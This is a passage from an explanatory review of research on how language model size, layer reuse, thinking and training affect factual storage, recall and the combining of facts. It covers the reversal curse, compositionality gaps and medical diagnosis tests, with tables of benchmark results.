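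For knowledge questions, the lowest point came at a larger model than is usually forecast, while for code it came at a smaller model trained on more text. The researchers noticed this pattern on about half of the datasets, then confirmed it on the rest.

The training text could have caused the difference, since 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% contained code. To check, Roberts and colleagues varied these shares. Adding code raised the optimal model size for code, so the mixture does matter. But when knowledge and code had equal shares, the optimal model size was still larger for knowledge. They suggest that code is easier to compress because many programs follow the same rules, while each fact must be stored separately. They had enough compute to run this check only at the smallest budget.

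This study uses code as a substitute for reasoning, though an imperfect one, because reasoning is hard to define. Programming tests that covered less common languages favoured larger models than tests of Python alone did, which suggests that writing code also requires a good deal of memory. The researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the reference answer, rather than running programs the model wrote.

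The equal-compute result also doesn't show that reasoning gains little from size, because larger models in those experiments had to train on less text. A skill could benefit more from text than from parameters under that restriction and still improve greatly when a developer adds parameters and keeps all the text. By contrast, both Llama 3 models in Zhou and colleagues' medical tests trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one used almost nine times as much computation.

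### Fast answers and corrections

In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu (2025) tried to measure the two gains separately. They had 15 models answer the same multiple-choice questions twice. The first time, each model could write only the letter of its answer, and the researchers took its accuracy as a measure of knowledge. The second time, it wrote out its thinking first, and they took the change in accuracy as a measure of reasoning. The table shows the results for Llama models on the MMLU exam questions.

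| Parameters | Fast answers right | Right after thinking | Net gain in points | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0.1 | 29.4% | 52.6% |
| 3 billion | 52.4% | 55.9% | 3.5 | 35.9% | 25.9% |
| 8 billion | 60.3% | 65.7% | 5.4 | 40.0% | 17.3% |
| 70 billion | 81.1% | 82.4% | 1.3 | 38.1% | 7.2% |

From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy without thinking rose by 46 points, while the gain from thinking rose by about one point. For Qwen models, the increases between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters were 25.6 and 5.4 points, respectively. In both families, the gain from thinking stopped growing at around 7 or 8 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues conclude that increasing model size improves knowledge more than reasoning.

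Part of this levelling off is arithmetic. If A is the share of fast answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers that thinking corrects and s the share of right answers that it spoils, then

net gain = c(1 − A) − sA

The 70-billion-parameter Llama had only 18.9 points of wrong fast answers to correct, while the 8-billion one had 39.7. If thinking had corrected the smaller model's wrong answers and spoiled its right ones at the larger model's rates, its net gain would have been 10.8 points instead of 5.4. By that measure, thinking was twice as useful in the larger model, and this may understate the difference because the questions the larger model first got wrong were probably harder.

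Between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, the share of wrong answers that thinking corrected hardly changed, but the share of right answers that it made wrong fell from about a quarter to 7%. Increasing model size seems to have reduced the errors thinking introduced more than it improved thinking's ability to find new answers.

Training changed the correction rate much more than model size did. QwQ, a thinking model with 32 billion parameters, corrected 54.6% of its wrong answers, while the ordinary Qwen model of the same size corrected 33.9%. QwQ's fast answers were slightly less accurate than the ordinary model's. We would expect these results if training can improve reasoning without adding facts.

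The division between knowledge and reasoning is still rough. A model computes a lot before it writes its first letter, so a fast answer can involve some reasoning. Thinking can also help a model recall a fact (see the next section). The effect of thinking depended heavily on the subject. Averaged over the 15 models, it raised scores by 19 points in mathematics and 0.5 in biology and medicine, and lowered them by 3 points in political science.

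### More computation without more parameters

Adding parameters normally gives a model both more storage and more computation. Researchers can separate the two by reusing layers. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each with its own parameters. If the text goes through the same layers again, the model does more computation but gains no new parameters for storing facts.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The 4th Dimension for Scaling Model Size*, tried this with very small models. To test storage, they trained models with 5 million and 20 million parameters to memorise a sequence of 640,000 random numbers. Reusing the layers barely changed how much of it the models retained. To test reasoning, they generated word problems that take 15 arithmetic steps to solve. A model with 50 million parameters solved 46.3% of new problems without reusing its layers and 62.05% when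 it reused them. A model with 150 million parameters solved 61.15% without reusing its layers.

With 500 test problems, the small lead over the larger model could easily be due to chance, but the 16-point improvement could not. More reuse did not always help, and one model did worse after more passes. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) independently supports the storage result. It repeated the invented-biography test on models with 1 million to 40 million parameters and found that they stored about two bits per parameter with or without reuse.

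Random numbers and artificial word problems are very different from professional work. Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) made a more realistic comparison in *Closing the Loop*. They trained three models on the same 310 billion pieces of mostly natural text: an ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters, a model of the same size that reuses its layers, and an ordinary model with 3.9 billion parameters. With three passes through its layers, the reuse model does as much computation per word as the larger model. The last column below shows how much of the gap between the two ordinary models the reuse model closed.

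| Test | Ordinary, 1.4 billion | Three passes, 1.4 billion | Ordinary, 3.9 billion | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 69.1 | 81.6 | 82.8 | 91% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 54.1 | 63.6 | 64.5 | 91% |
| DROP (reading and simple calculation) | 38.6 | 57.4 | 58.6 | 94% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 46.5 | 55.9 | 58.2 | 81% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exams) | 17.5 | 24.3 | 28.2 | 63% |
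| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 46.2 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 49% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 57.3 | 58.9 | 67.9 | 15% |

Extra computation almost made up for the missing parameters in mathematics and reading. It helped less on tests that require more knowledge of the world, probably because it added no storage. But it still raised the MMLU score by 9.4 points, so either many of those exam questions require reasoning, or extra passes help a model use facts it has stored. None of the seven tests measures only factual recall. The researchers also trained each model only once, so small differences mean little.

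Reusing layers also takes as much computation as adding new ones. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) fitted a scaling law to 116 training runs and found that running layers r times is equivalent to multiplying their parameters by about r⁰·⁴⁶. Four passes are therefore equivalent to having 1.9 times the parameters, but take four times the computation. In one of their examples, a model with reused layers and 410 million parameters predicted text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as one with a billion. The law describes average error in predicting text, most of which is not mathematics, so it doesn't contradict the much larger gains in mathematics.

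### Why the medical results seem to disagree

These experiments suggest that parameters matter more for knowledge than for reasoning. Zhou and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion from their medical tests, where model size mattered more for applying knowledge than for recalling it.

The two studies measured different things. Yang and colleagues subtracted the fast answer from the final one, so their measure of reasoning leaves out most of what the model already knew. Zhou and colleagues measured the whole score on an applied task, which depends on facts as well as reasoning. A larger model that reasoned no better than a smaller one could still diagnose more patients correctly because it knew more about their diseases.

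Several explanations could account for a larger gain in application, and they lead to different predictions.

| Possible explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The result depends on measuring gains as ratios | The larger gain in application disappears on other scales |
| Applied tasks require rarer facts | Supplying those facts brings small and large models closer together |
| Applied tasks require several facts at once | Scores on the separate facts predict the score on the whole task |
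| Applied tasks require more computation | Thinking or reusing layers helps a small model catch up without new facts |
| Larger models spoil fewer correct steps | Their lead grows with the number of steps, even when both models have every fact |

As the medical scores showed, much depends on whether gains are measured in points or as a ratio. The other explanations matter mainly for the reworked exam questions, where Llama 3 gained more than on the exam by both measures.

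A larger model could produce such a result without reasoning any better, because the problems require several facts. Suppose a smaller model recalls each relevant fact 60% of the time and a larger one 80% of the time. If a problem requires four facts and each is recalled independently, the smaller model will have all four 13% of the time and the larger one 41% of the time. The gap between the models grows from 20 points on single facts to 28 on the problem, and the ratio grows from 1.3 to 3.2. A later section looks at whether models that have all the facts can also combine them.

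Thinking raised DeepSeek's score far more on the reworked questions than on the hospital cases. This is some evidence that computation matters, but a lack of it does not seem to be the main problem in the hospital cases. Llama 3's gain came mostly from one question format. Medical training also helped the smaller model on that format, so differences in training may explain the gain better than anything in the table.

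The medical scores cannot separate stored knowledge from reasoning ability, because they do not show which of the necessary facts each model had. Researchers could measure how much of a larger model's lead comes from having stored more facts by testing a small and a large model from the same family on the same patient cases, with and without the necessary facts supplied.

### Model size and release date

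Anyone who compares models from different years risks crediting size with improvements that came from better training. Newer models tend to be larger, but they also differ in their training text, post-training and how much reasoning text they generate before answering.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, separated the effects of model size and release date on factual recall. The test has 1,311 questions in seven levels of obscurity, from facts that a tiny model knows to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Within each level, accuracy followed an S-shaped curve as model size increased, and it began to rise at larger sizes for more obscure facts.

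Li then asked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, too little to distinguish from no change. By contrast, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month at a given size.

The close match between recall and size is partly a product of how Li chose the questions. Li used six models of increasing size to set each question's level, and dropped questions that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one missed. But models of a given size also showed almost no improvement over time on SimpleQA, a factual test that Li did not design. Only ten models had published SimpleQA scores, so this is modest support. The rise in GPQA Diamond scores may overstate the improvement in reasoning if developers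 have trained their models for that kind of question.

Recall scores can be misleading for comparing model generations, because training methods can change the scores even when stored knowledge stays the same. Claude Opus's score on Li's questions fell from 73.5% to 61.9% between versions 4.6 and 4.8. Li attributes such drops mostly to newer models not answering when they are unsure, which earns no credit on the test.

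### Small models trained to reason

If facts need parameters and reasoning mostly needs training and computation, a developer should be able to build a small model that reasons well and knows little. OrbitLM, which Marchenko and colleagues released in October 2026, comes close. It has 1.86 billion parameters, passes text through its layers up to four times and thinks before it answers. The researchers tested it alongside other small models:

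| Model | Parameters | MATH-500 | AIME 2026 | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OrbitLM | 1.86 billion | 91.0 | 67.3 | 53.1 | 27.0 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1.4 billion | 91.6 | 72.9 | 65.1 | 25.6 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 2.6 billion | 96.0 | 82.4 | 72.6 | 42.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 3 billion | 92.8 | 75.5 | 57.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 billion | 74.4 | 43.9 | 65.6 | 53.0 |

MATH-500 and AIME are sets of competition math problems. An AIME problem counts as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, so a single attempt would score lower. GPQA Diamond questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

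OrbitLM solved 91% of the MATH-500 problems but did barely better than guessing on GPQA Diamond. GPQA Diamond questions require both specialist knowledge and reasoning, so a weakness in either could explain the low score. OrbitLM's mathematics scores make a general inability to reason unlikely, so missing scientific knowledge is a more likely cause. But OrbitLM may have learned to reason mainly about mathematics, which would leave it weak in science even if it knew the facts.

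Qwen3.5-2B is about the same size as OrbitLM but scored 26 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 17 points lower on MATH-500. Parameter count therefore does not determine what a small model is good at. OrbitLM trained on 1.48 trillion pieces of text, a small amount by current standards, and does almost three times as much computation per word as Qwen3.5-2B. Its developers could probably have made it more knowledgeable without making it larger.

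Letting a small model think longer is unlikely to make up for missing facts. Li compared 30 models with and without thinking and found that thinking raised factual recall by only 2.3 points on average. The improvement was greatest for moderately obscure facts and disappeared for the most obscure ones, which the models had probably never stored.

The two Ouro models are the best guide to what extra parameters add, since both are reasoning models trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. The larger one scored 17.1 points higher on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and 4.4 points higher on MATH-500. The smaller model was already close to a perfect score on MATH-500, so it had little room to improve there. The larger model eliminated about half of the smaller one's errors in mathematics, compared with less than a quarter in science.

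## Facts that are stored but not recalled

A model may store a fact during training and still fail to recall it when a problem presents it in an unfamiliar form. For example, a textbook might name pancreatitis first and then describe its signs. A model that learned about the disease this way might answer an exam question about pancreatitis correctly but never suggest that diagnosis for a patient with those signs.

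### How WikiProfile separates storage from recall

Calderon and colleagues tested this hypothesis with WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The ten questions do three different jobs:

- **Two test encoding.** Given the Wikipedia passage up to Paterson's name, the model must either continue it or answer a question about the bassist's name.
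- **Four test recall.** Two ask, in different words, which bassist helped to form Love and Money. These are direct questions, because they follow the order of the passage. The other two are reverse questions, which ask for the band that Paterson formed.
- **Four test recognition.** They repeat the recall questions with four answer options.

Thirteen models answered every question eight times. Another model marked each answer as correct, incorrect or impossible to grade, for example because it was too vague. The grade for a question is

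g = c / (c + i)

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. Three correct answers, one incorrect answer and four that cannot be graded give 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. As described earlier, a fact counts as encoded if the grade is above 0.5 on either encoding question, and as known only if it is above 0.5 on all four recall questions. The models answered the recall questions both with and without thinking, so the fact about Paterson can have any of five profiles:

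| Reproduces the name from the passage | Passes all four recall questions without thinking | Passes all four with thinking | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Not needed | Direct recall |
| Yes | No | Yes | Recall with thinking |
| Yes | No | No | Recall failure |
| No | No | Yes | Inference without encoding |
| No | No | No | Encoding failure |

Inference without encoding means that the model probably worked out the answer from other facts about the musicians. This was rare in most models.

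The next table gives results for the Gemma 3 family and two frontier models from late 2025. The first four columns of figures are percentages of all facts. The last column gives the share of encoded facts that the model recalled without thinking.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Not recalled | Direct recall among encoded facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 6% |
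| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 24% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 37% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 74% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts despite having encoded them. When these models get a Wikipedia fact wrong, they have usually stored the fact but could not recall it.

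Calderon and colleagues conclude that increasing a model's size helps it store more facts but does not necessarily help it recall them. In the Gemma family, the share of facts that were encoded but not recalled rose from 13% at 1 billion parameters to about 32% at 27 billion. But a model that encodes more facts also has more facts that it can fail to recall. Direct recall of encoded facts rose from 6% to 47%, so the larger Gemma models were better at both storing and recalling facts. These figures may understate the improvement in recall, since the facts that only the larger models encoded were probably harder.

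### How much of the gap comes from the test

WikiProfile's scoring rules create part of the gap between encoding and recall. It counts a fact as encoded if a model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if the model passes all four. If a model had an independent 80% chance of passing each question, it would pass at least one of two 96% of the time and all four only 41% of the time. Results on questions about the same fact are not independent, so the real effect is smaller.

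GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. If the test had used only the direct questions, 17% of its encoded facts would have counted as not recalled, instead of about 35%, so the added requirement to answer the reverse questions accounts for about half of GPT-5's recall gap.

Lucky guesses are a less serious problem. The opening passage, typically about 100 words, might help a model guess the missing name. But when Calderon and colleagues raised the passing grade from 0.5 to 0.99, the frontier models still counted as encoding nearly all the facts.

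Rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons, although these compared overall scores and could miss wordings that helped with some facts and hurt with others. A fact's rarity mattered much more. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most-visited pages but only 63.3% of those from the least-visited.

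### The reversal curse

The difficulty with reverse questions was already known. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on sentences about invented people, such as Uriah Hawthorne, composer of "Abyssal Melodies". Each person's sentences always put either the name or the description first. When given a description and asked for the name, the model was right 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training, and never if the name had. In the second case, it rated the right name no more likely than a random one. Larger versions of GPT-3 did no better than smaller ones.

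The models could easily reverse the sentence when it was in the prompt, so they did not lack the logic. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) likewise traces the problem to word order in training, and found that models trained on both orders answered about equally well in both directions. But Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that the problem persists even in models trained on trillions of pieces of text, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order.

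Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It named a parent for 79% of 1,000 celebrities, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When given the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because celebrities' parents appear in much less text than the celebrities themselves, and GPT-4 may have learned to withhold information about private individuals.

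Calderon and colleagues attribute the curse to trouble recalling facts in reverse, and conclude that models do store the link in both directions. The earlier results suggested that models never learn the reverse of a fact, but the models in this study could recognise reversed facts that they could not produce. With four options to choose from, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both.

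However, answer options can turn a reverse question into several direct ones. If the options are four bands, the model can recall each band's bassist and pick the one whose bassist is Paterson. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found evidence that models do something like this. They trained six models with 7 billion to 13 billion parameters on facts about the people Berglund and colleagues invented, then asked for the name that matched each description.

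| Order in training | Score without options | Score with four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | 85–94% | 22–31% |

Models trained with the description first could name the person unaided, but when they had to pick the right name from four options, they did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. When Lin and colleagues asked several of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the models nearly always started from a name. This works if training put the name first, because the model can recall each person's description and compare it with the question. A model can therefore recognise a reversed fact without having stored it in reverse.

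In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined models that had overcome the reversal curse through a different kind of training. If a model stored one fact that it could use in both directions, its representations of "A is B" and "B is A" should be similar. They were far apart, and in one of the two kinds of model, the reverse looked no more closely related to the original than an unrelated fact did. The models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and the method could have missed a more complicated connection. But if each direction must be stored separately, some of WikiProfile's recall failures are encoding failures, because its encoding questions test only the original direction.

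### Evidence from hints and training

Another test for stored facts is to give the model a hint too small to contain the whole answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) supplied the first token of the right answer, which is a word or part of one. They tested 16 models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions. In all but the three weakest models, the hint corrected 40–50% of the wrong answers. Larger models made fewer errors, but the hint corrected about the same share of them.

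A hint can also help a model guess. Someone who knows only that an Olympic host city starts with "P" might say Paris. To check for guessing, Sok and colleagues compared the right first token with a wrong one that fit the same type of answer and had about the same probability under the model. Four models continued more confidently from the right token in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The models therefore had some knowledge of the answers, but guessing may explain many of the corrections.

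Naming something from a description is the task closest to diagnosis. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, gave six models definitions and asked for the words. One definition described a country managing its international relations without consulting others. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times out of 21. When told that the word began with "u", it answered "unilateralism" 20 times out of 20.

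Of all the English words that a model had missed 21 times, it produced 61.6% when given the correct first letter, 11.2% when it tried again without a hint, and 4.8% when given a wrong letter. The model may have searched for a word that fitted both the definition and the letter, but it must have stored the word to find it. The same might be true of disease names, though Xia and colleagues did not test them as a group. The correct first letter helped with only 2% of 300 facts of other kinds.

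Training can improve how well models recall facts without a hint. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and the training program strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. The models had to answer without thinking first, and the test questions covered different facts from the training questions.

| Model | Natural Questions score before training | After training |
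|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 21.4% | 34.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 27.9% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 34.6% | 49.6% |

After training, the 7-billion-parameter model did almost as well as the untrained model ten times its size. Part of the improvement may have come from learning what kind of answer the test expects, but ordinary training on the right answers raised the model's score only to 23.7%. With 256 attempts at each question, the untrained models could usually produce the answers that the trained models gave on their first attempt. This suggests that training mostly made stored facts easier to recall, though some of the untrained models' correct answers will have been lucky guesses. Training brought little or no improvement on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts that the models rarely got right before training.

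A small model's poor recall therefore does not prove that it is too small to hold the facts.

### How thinking helps recall

When models trained to think were tested on WikiProfile, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of those they had not encoded. Thinking therefore mainly helped them recall facts they already had. Calderon and colleagues also prompted the Gemma models, which had no such training, to work step by step. This recovered about 4% of the 1-billion-parameter model's unrecalled facts and 21% of the 27-billion-parameter model's, but it made the Gemma models' answers less consistent.

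Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons why thinking helps even with questions that need only one fact. The first is extra computation. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 20.6% on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA without thinking, and 26.2% when they replaced its thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Repeating the sentence too many times made the results worse, and it never helped as much as real thinking.

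The second reason is that recalling one fact can help the model recall another. The model could not name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, but when allowed to think, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's thinking and removed any that gave away the answer. Supplying the remaining facts in the prompt produced most of the benefit of thinking, even with thinking switched off.

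But a wrong fact can also lead the model to a wrong answer. The final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every fact in the model's thinking was correct, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was wrong. Part of this difference arises because hard questions produce more wrong facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained between attempts at the same question.

Thinking also reduced the difference between GPT-5's direct and reverse recall from 9 percentage points to 2, possibly because a thinking model can supply its own answer options. It can list several bands, recall the members of each and find the one that included Paterson.

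These gains look much larger than the 2.3-point average Li found across 30 models. Li's test also included very easy and very obscure facts, for which thinking can do little. WikiProfile requires a model to pass all four questions, so a modest improvement on each can turn many failures into passes.

### From symptoms to disease

Recall failures could partly explain why models do worse on open-ended diagnosis than on multiple-choice exams. When an exam question lists four diseases, the model can start from each disease and recall its signs, which is the order textbooks use. A patient's case has no such list, so the model has to recall the disease from the signs. This problem should be worst for rare diseases, because few texts describe them. Texts about common diseases are more likely to include both orders, as with chapters on pancreatitis and guides to the causes of abdominal pain.

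For a frontier model that thinks before answering, the direction of the question probably causes little of the drop on applied problems. GPT-5's remaining 2-point difference between directions is far smaller than the gaps between medical exams and simulated consultations. Question direction can cause a larger drop in small models and in models that answer without thinking.

WikiProfile may still be a poor guide to specialist practice. Its facts come from an encyclopedia, and models may have encoded far fewer of the details that specialists use. It also excludes any question with more than one right answer, but a doctor assessing abdominal pain has to think of several possible diseases and decide which fits best.

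A medical version of WikiProfile would help settle how much recall matters. Before giving a model a patient's case, researchers could check which facts about pancreatitis it has encoded and which of those it can recall. Calderon and colleagues designed the WikiProfile method so that others could apply it to specialist texts, and they estimated the cost at about $500 per frontier model.

The applied tests in medicine suggest a limit to how much failed recall can explain. If a model has stored a fact but cannot recall it, showing it the fact should help. In the dental study, letting models search the guidelines helped far less than giving them the patient's details. The search may not always have found the right passage, but failed recall is unlikely to explain most of the points that the models lost in the interviews. It explains even less of Claude Opus 5's failures in Fang and colleagues'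 simulated consultations, where the model usually named the right disease but often left out required actions.

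## Facts that are recalled singly but not combined

A model that can recall two facts may still fail a question that needs both. This happens often when the model must answer immediately, and much less often when it can write down the first fact before recalling the second. Larger models usually combine facts better, but the problem remained in tests of models with up to 405 billion parameters.

### Why the order of the layers matters

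*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) tested models on completing sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The correct completion requires two facts, that John Lennon performed the song and that his wife was Yoko Ono. Researchers call Lennon the bridge entity because he connects the two facts but appears in neither the question nor the answer.

Suppose a question requires a model to identify John Lennon and then recall his wife. A model that answers immediately must do both in a single pass through its layers, which run in a fixed order. If it identifies Lennon at layer 18 but stores his marriage at layer 9, it has already passed the layer that could supply Ono. A model that writes out its reasoning first can write "John Lennon" and then process those words from the first layer, so it can reach layer 9 with Lennon already identified.

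Biran and colleagues looked for these steps in six models with 6.9 billion to 70 billion parameters. At each layer, a model represents a word as a list of numbers, called its internal state. They copied the state of the word "Imagine" into a separate prompt that makes the model describe what the state represents. When the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at about layer 8 of 40, on average, and the final answer at about layer 17.

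The researchers then tried to repair wrong answers by copying a state from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that it passed through the layers in between a second time. For up to 66% of the wrong answers, at least one choice of layers produced the correct answer. This supports the idea that models sometimes identify Lennon too late, but the timing data are less clear. The bridge entity appeared three layers later in failures than in successes in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, but slightly earlier in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

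This account fits longer chains poorly. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined questions that require up to four facts. On four-fact questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, they could detect the final answer at about layer 4, before the first bridge entity at about layer 6. They suggest that the model recalls many related facts at once in its early layers and selects among them later. They saw no such reversal in two-fact questions.

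Llama 3 also failed more often when it had to combine more facts. Among the questions for which it recalled every fact separately, it missed 41% of those that required two facts and 59% of those that required three or four.

### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap. It is the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong, out of those for which it knows all the separate facts:

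gap = 1 − (combined questions answered correctly) / (combined questions with all facts known)

Both counts include only questions for which the model knows both facts. If there are 80 such questions and the model answers 48 correctly, its gap is 1 − 48/80 = 40%. A model that only learned more facts would answer more questions correctly, but its gap would stay the same. Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on encyclopaedic questions and found that the gap did not shrink as the models grew.

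Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) found a different result with newer models. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, they measured the gap on four tasks, including giving the birth year of a book's author and translating the opposite of an English word into Spanish.

| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
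| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which thinks | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini, which thinks | 49% | 18% |

Larger models therefore did better, but each increase in size helped less than the one before, and Llama 3 did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The gap covers only questions whose individual facts the model knows, so better recall of single facts cannot by itself explain the improvement.

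But a larger model may also have memorised more of the combined answers. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" without working out the year, because her name and the country often appear together. They excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. A book's title and its author's birth year can easily appear on the same page, so some of Llama 3's improvement may come from this kind of shortcut.

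Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked inside a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3. When it translated the opposite of a word into Spanish, the English opposite appeared in its middle layers. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they usually found no trace of the director, even when the year was right. Tasks that left a trace were only slightly more likely to have high scores. Models therefore seem to have more than one way to answer such questions, and only some of these ways depend on finding the bridge entity early enough.

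### Facts that a model has never seen together

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ruled out shortcuts by teaching four models, including GPT-4o, invented facts about fictional people. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. During training, the models also practised on questions that required combining such facts about 450 other sets of people and cities. They then had to say where Russ's spouse was born.

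The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. On questions that combined those facts, they did well when they could write out the steps but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

The order in which the layers store the two facts does not explain this failure. If models stored facts in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, so accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 by training only the lower layers on who was married to whom and only the higher layers on where the spouses were born, but the model still failed.

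They suggest instead that the model learns "Hay" in two incompatible forms. It learns to produce the word "Hay" from the sentence about Russ's marriage, and to start from that word from the sentence about Hay's birthplace. Partway through a single pass, the model represents Hay only as an internal state for producing the word, and it may not be able to use that state to look anything up.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found support for this idea in small models they trained from scratch. The models learned 40,000 invented facts and practised answering questions that each combined two facts, but 5% of the facts never appeared in these questions. The models could later use one of these held-out facts as the first step in answering a new question, but never as the second.

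The researchers then built models that pass text through the same layers twice. The internal state from the first pass enters layers that have learned to process ordinary words, so the model has to represent that state and the words in the same form. These models correctly answered 97% of the questions in which only the second fact was unpractised, and 84% of those in which both facts were. On questions made from real facts in ordinary language, the scores were 79% and 66% respectively. Reusing layers had also greatly improved the mathematics scores of Marchenko and colleagues' models, perhaps partly for the same reason.

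Models can sometimes combine a new fact with one from pretraining. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 invented facts, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, and then asked questions that also required a real fact, such as who created that language. The model answered about 20% of these questions correctly without reasoning step by step first. It could recall only about 65% of the real facts, so it combined the two facts in roughly three in ten of the cases where it could recall both. It also did better than chance at combining two invented facts when both had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

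*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) likewise attributes the gap to what models see in pretraining rather than their capacity. At every size tested, models that recalled single facts almost perfectly did no better than chance when they had to combine them.

Many specialist facts appear together in one source. A textbook chapter on pancreatitis gives the typical pain, the lipase threshold and the number of criteria needed for diagnosis within a few pages, so a model should find these easier to combine than Russ's marriage and Hay's birthplace. A model is more likely to fail when the facts come from separate sources, such as one paper on which gene is active in a tissue and another on which drug acts on that gene.

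### The Knowing–Using Gap

Dai, Rao and colleagues, in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, tested facts of this kind. They took them from a biomedical database and a database of academic papers. Before training, the models could answer only 4–6% of questions about them. The researchers then taught each model 1,000 facts at a time by fine-tuning, a round of further training on a small set of text, and tested it on two kinds of question:

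| | Chained question | Intersection question |
|---|---|---|
| Facts taught | The embryo expresses the gene IGFBP3. The drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. | The protein ALB carries the drug acitretin. ALB also carries propiolactone. Acitretin can cause tinnitus. |
| Question | Which drug targets a gene that the embryo expresses? | Which protein carries both acitretin and propiolactone? |
| Answer | Mecasermin | ALB |

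The Knowing–Using Gap is a model's accuracy on the single facts minus its accuracy on questions that require them.

| Model | Single facts (biomedical) | Chained (biomedical) | Chained (academic) | Intersection (biomedical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 99.8% | 7.8% | 4.6% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 99.7% | 11.4% | 5.2% | 79.8% |
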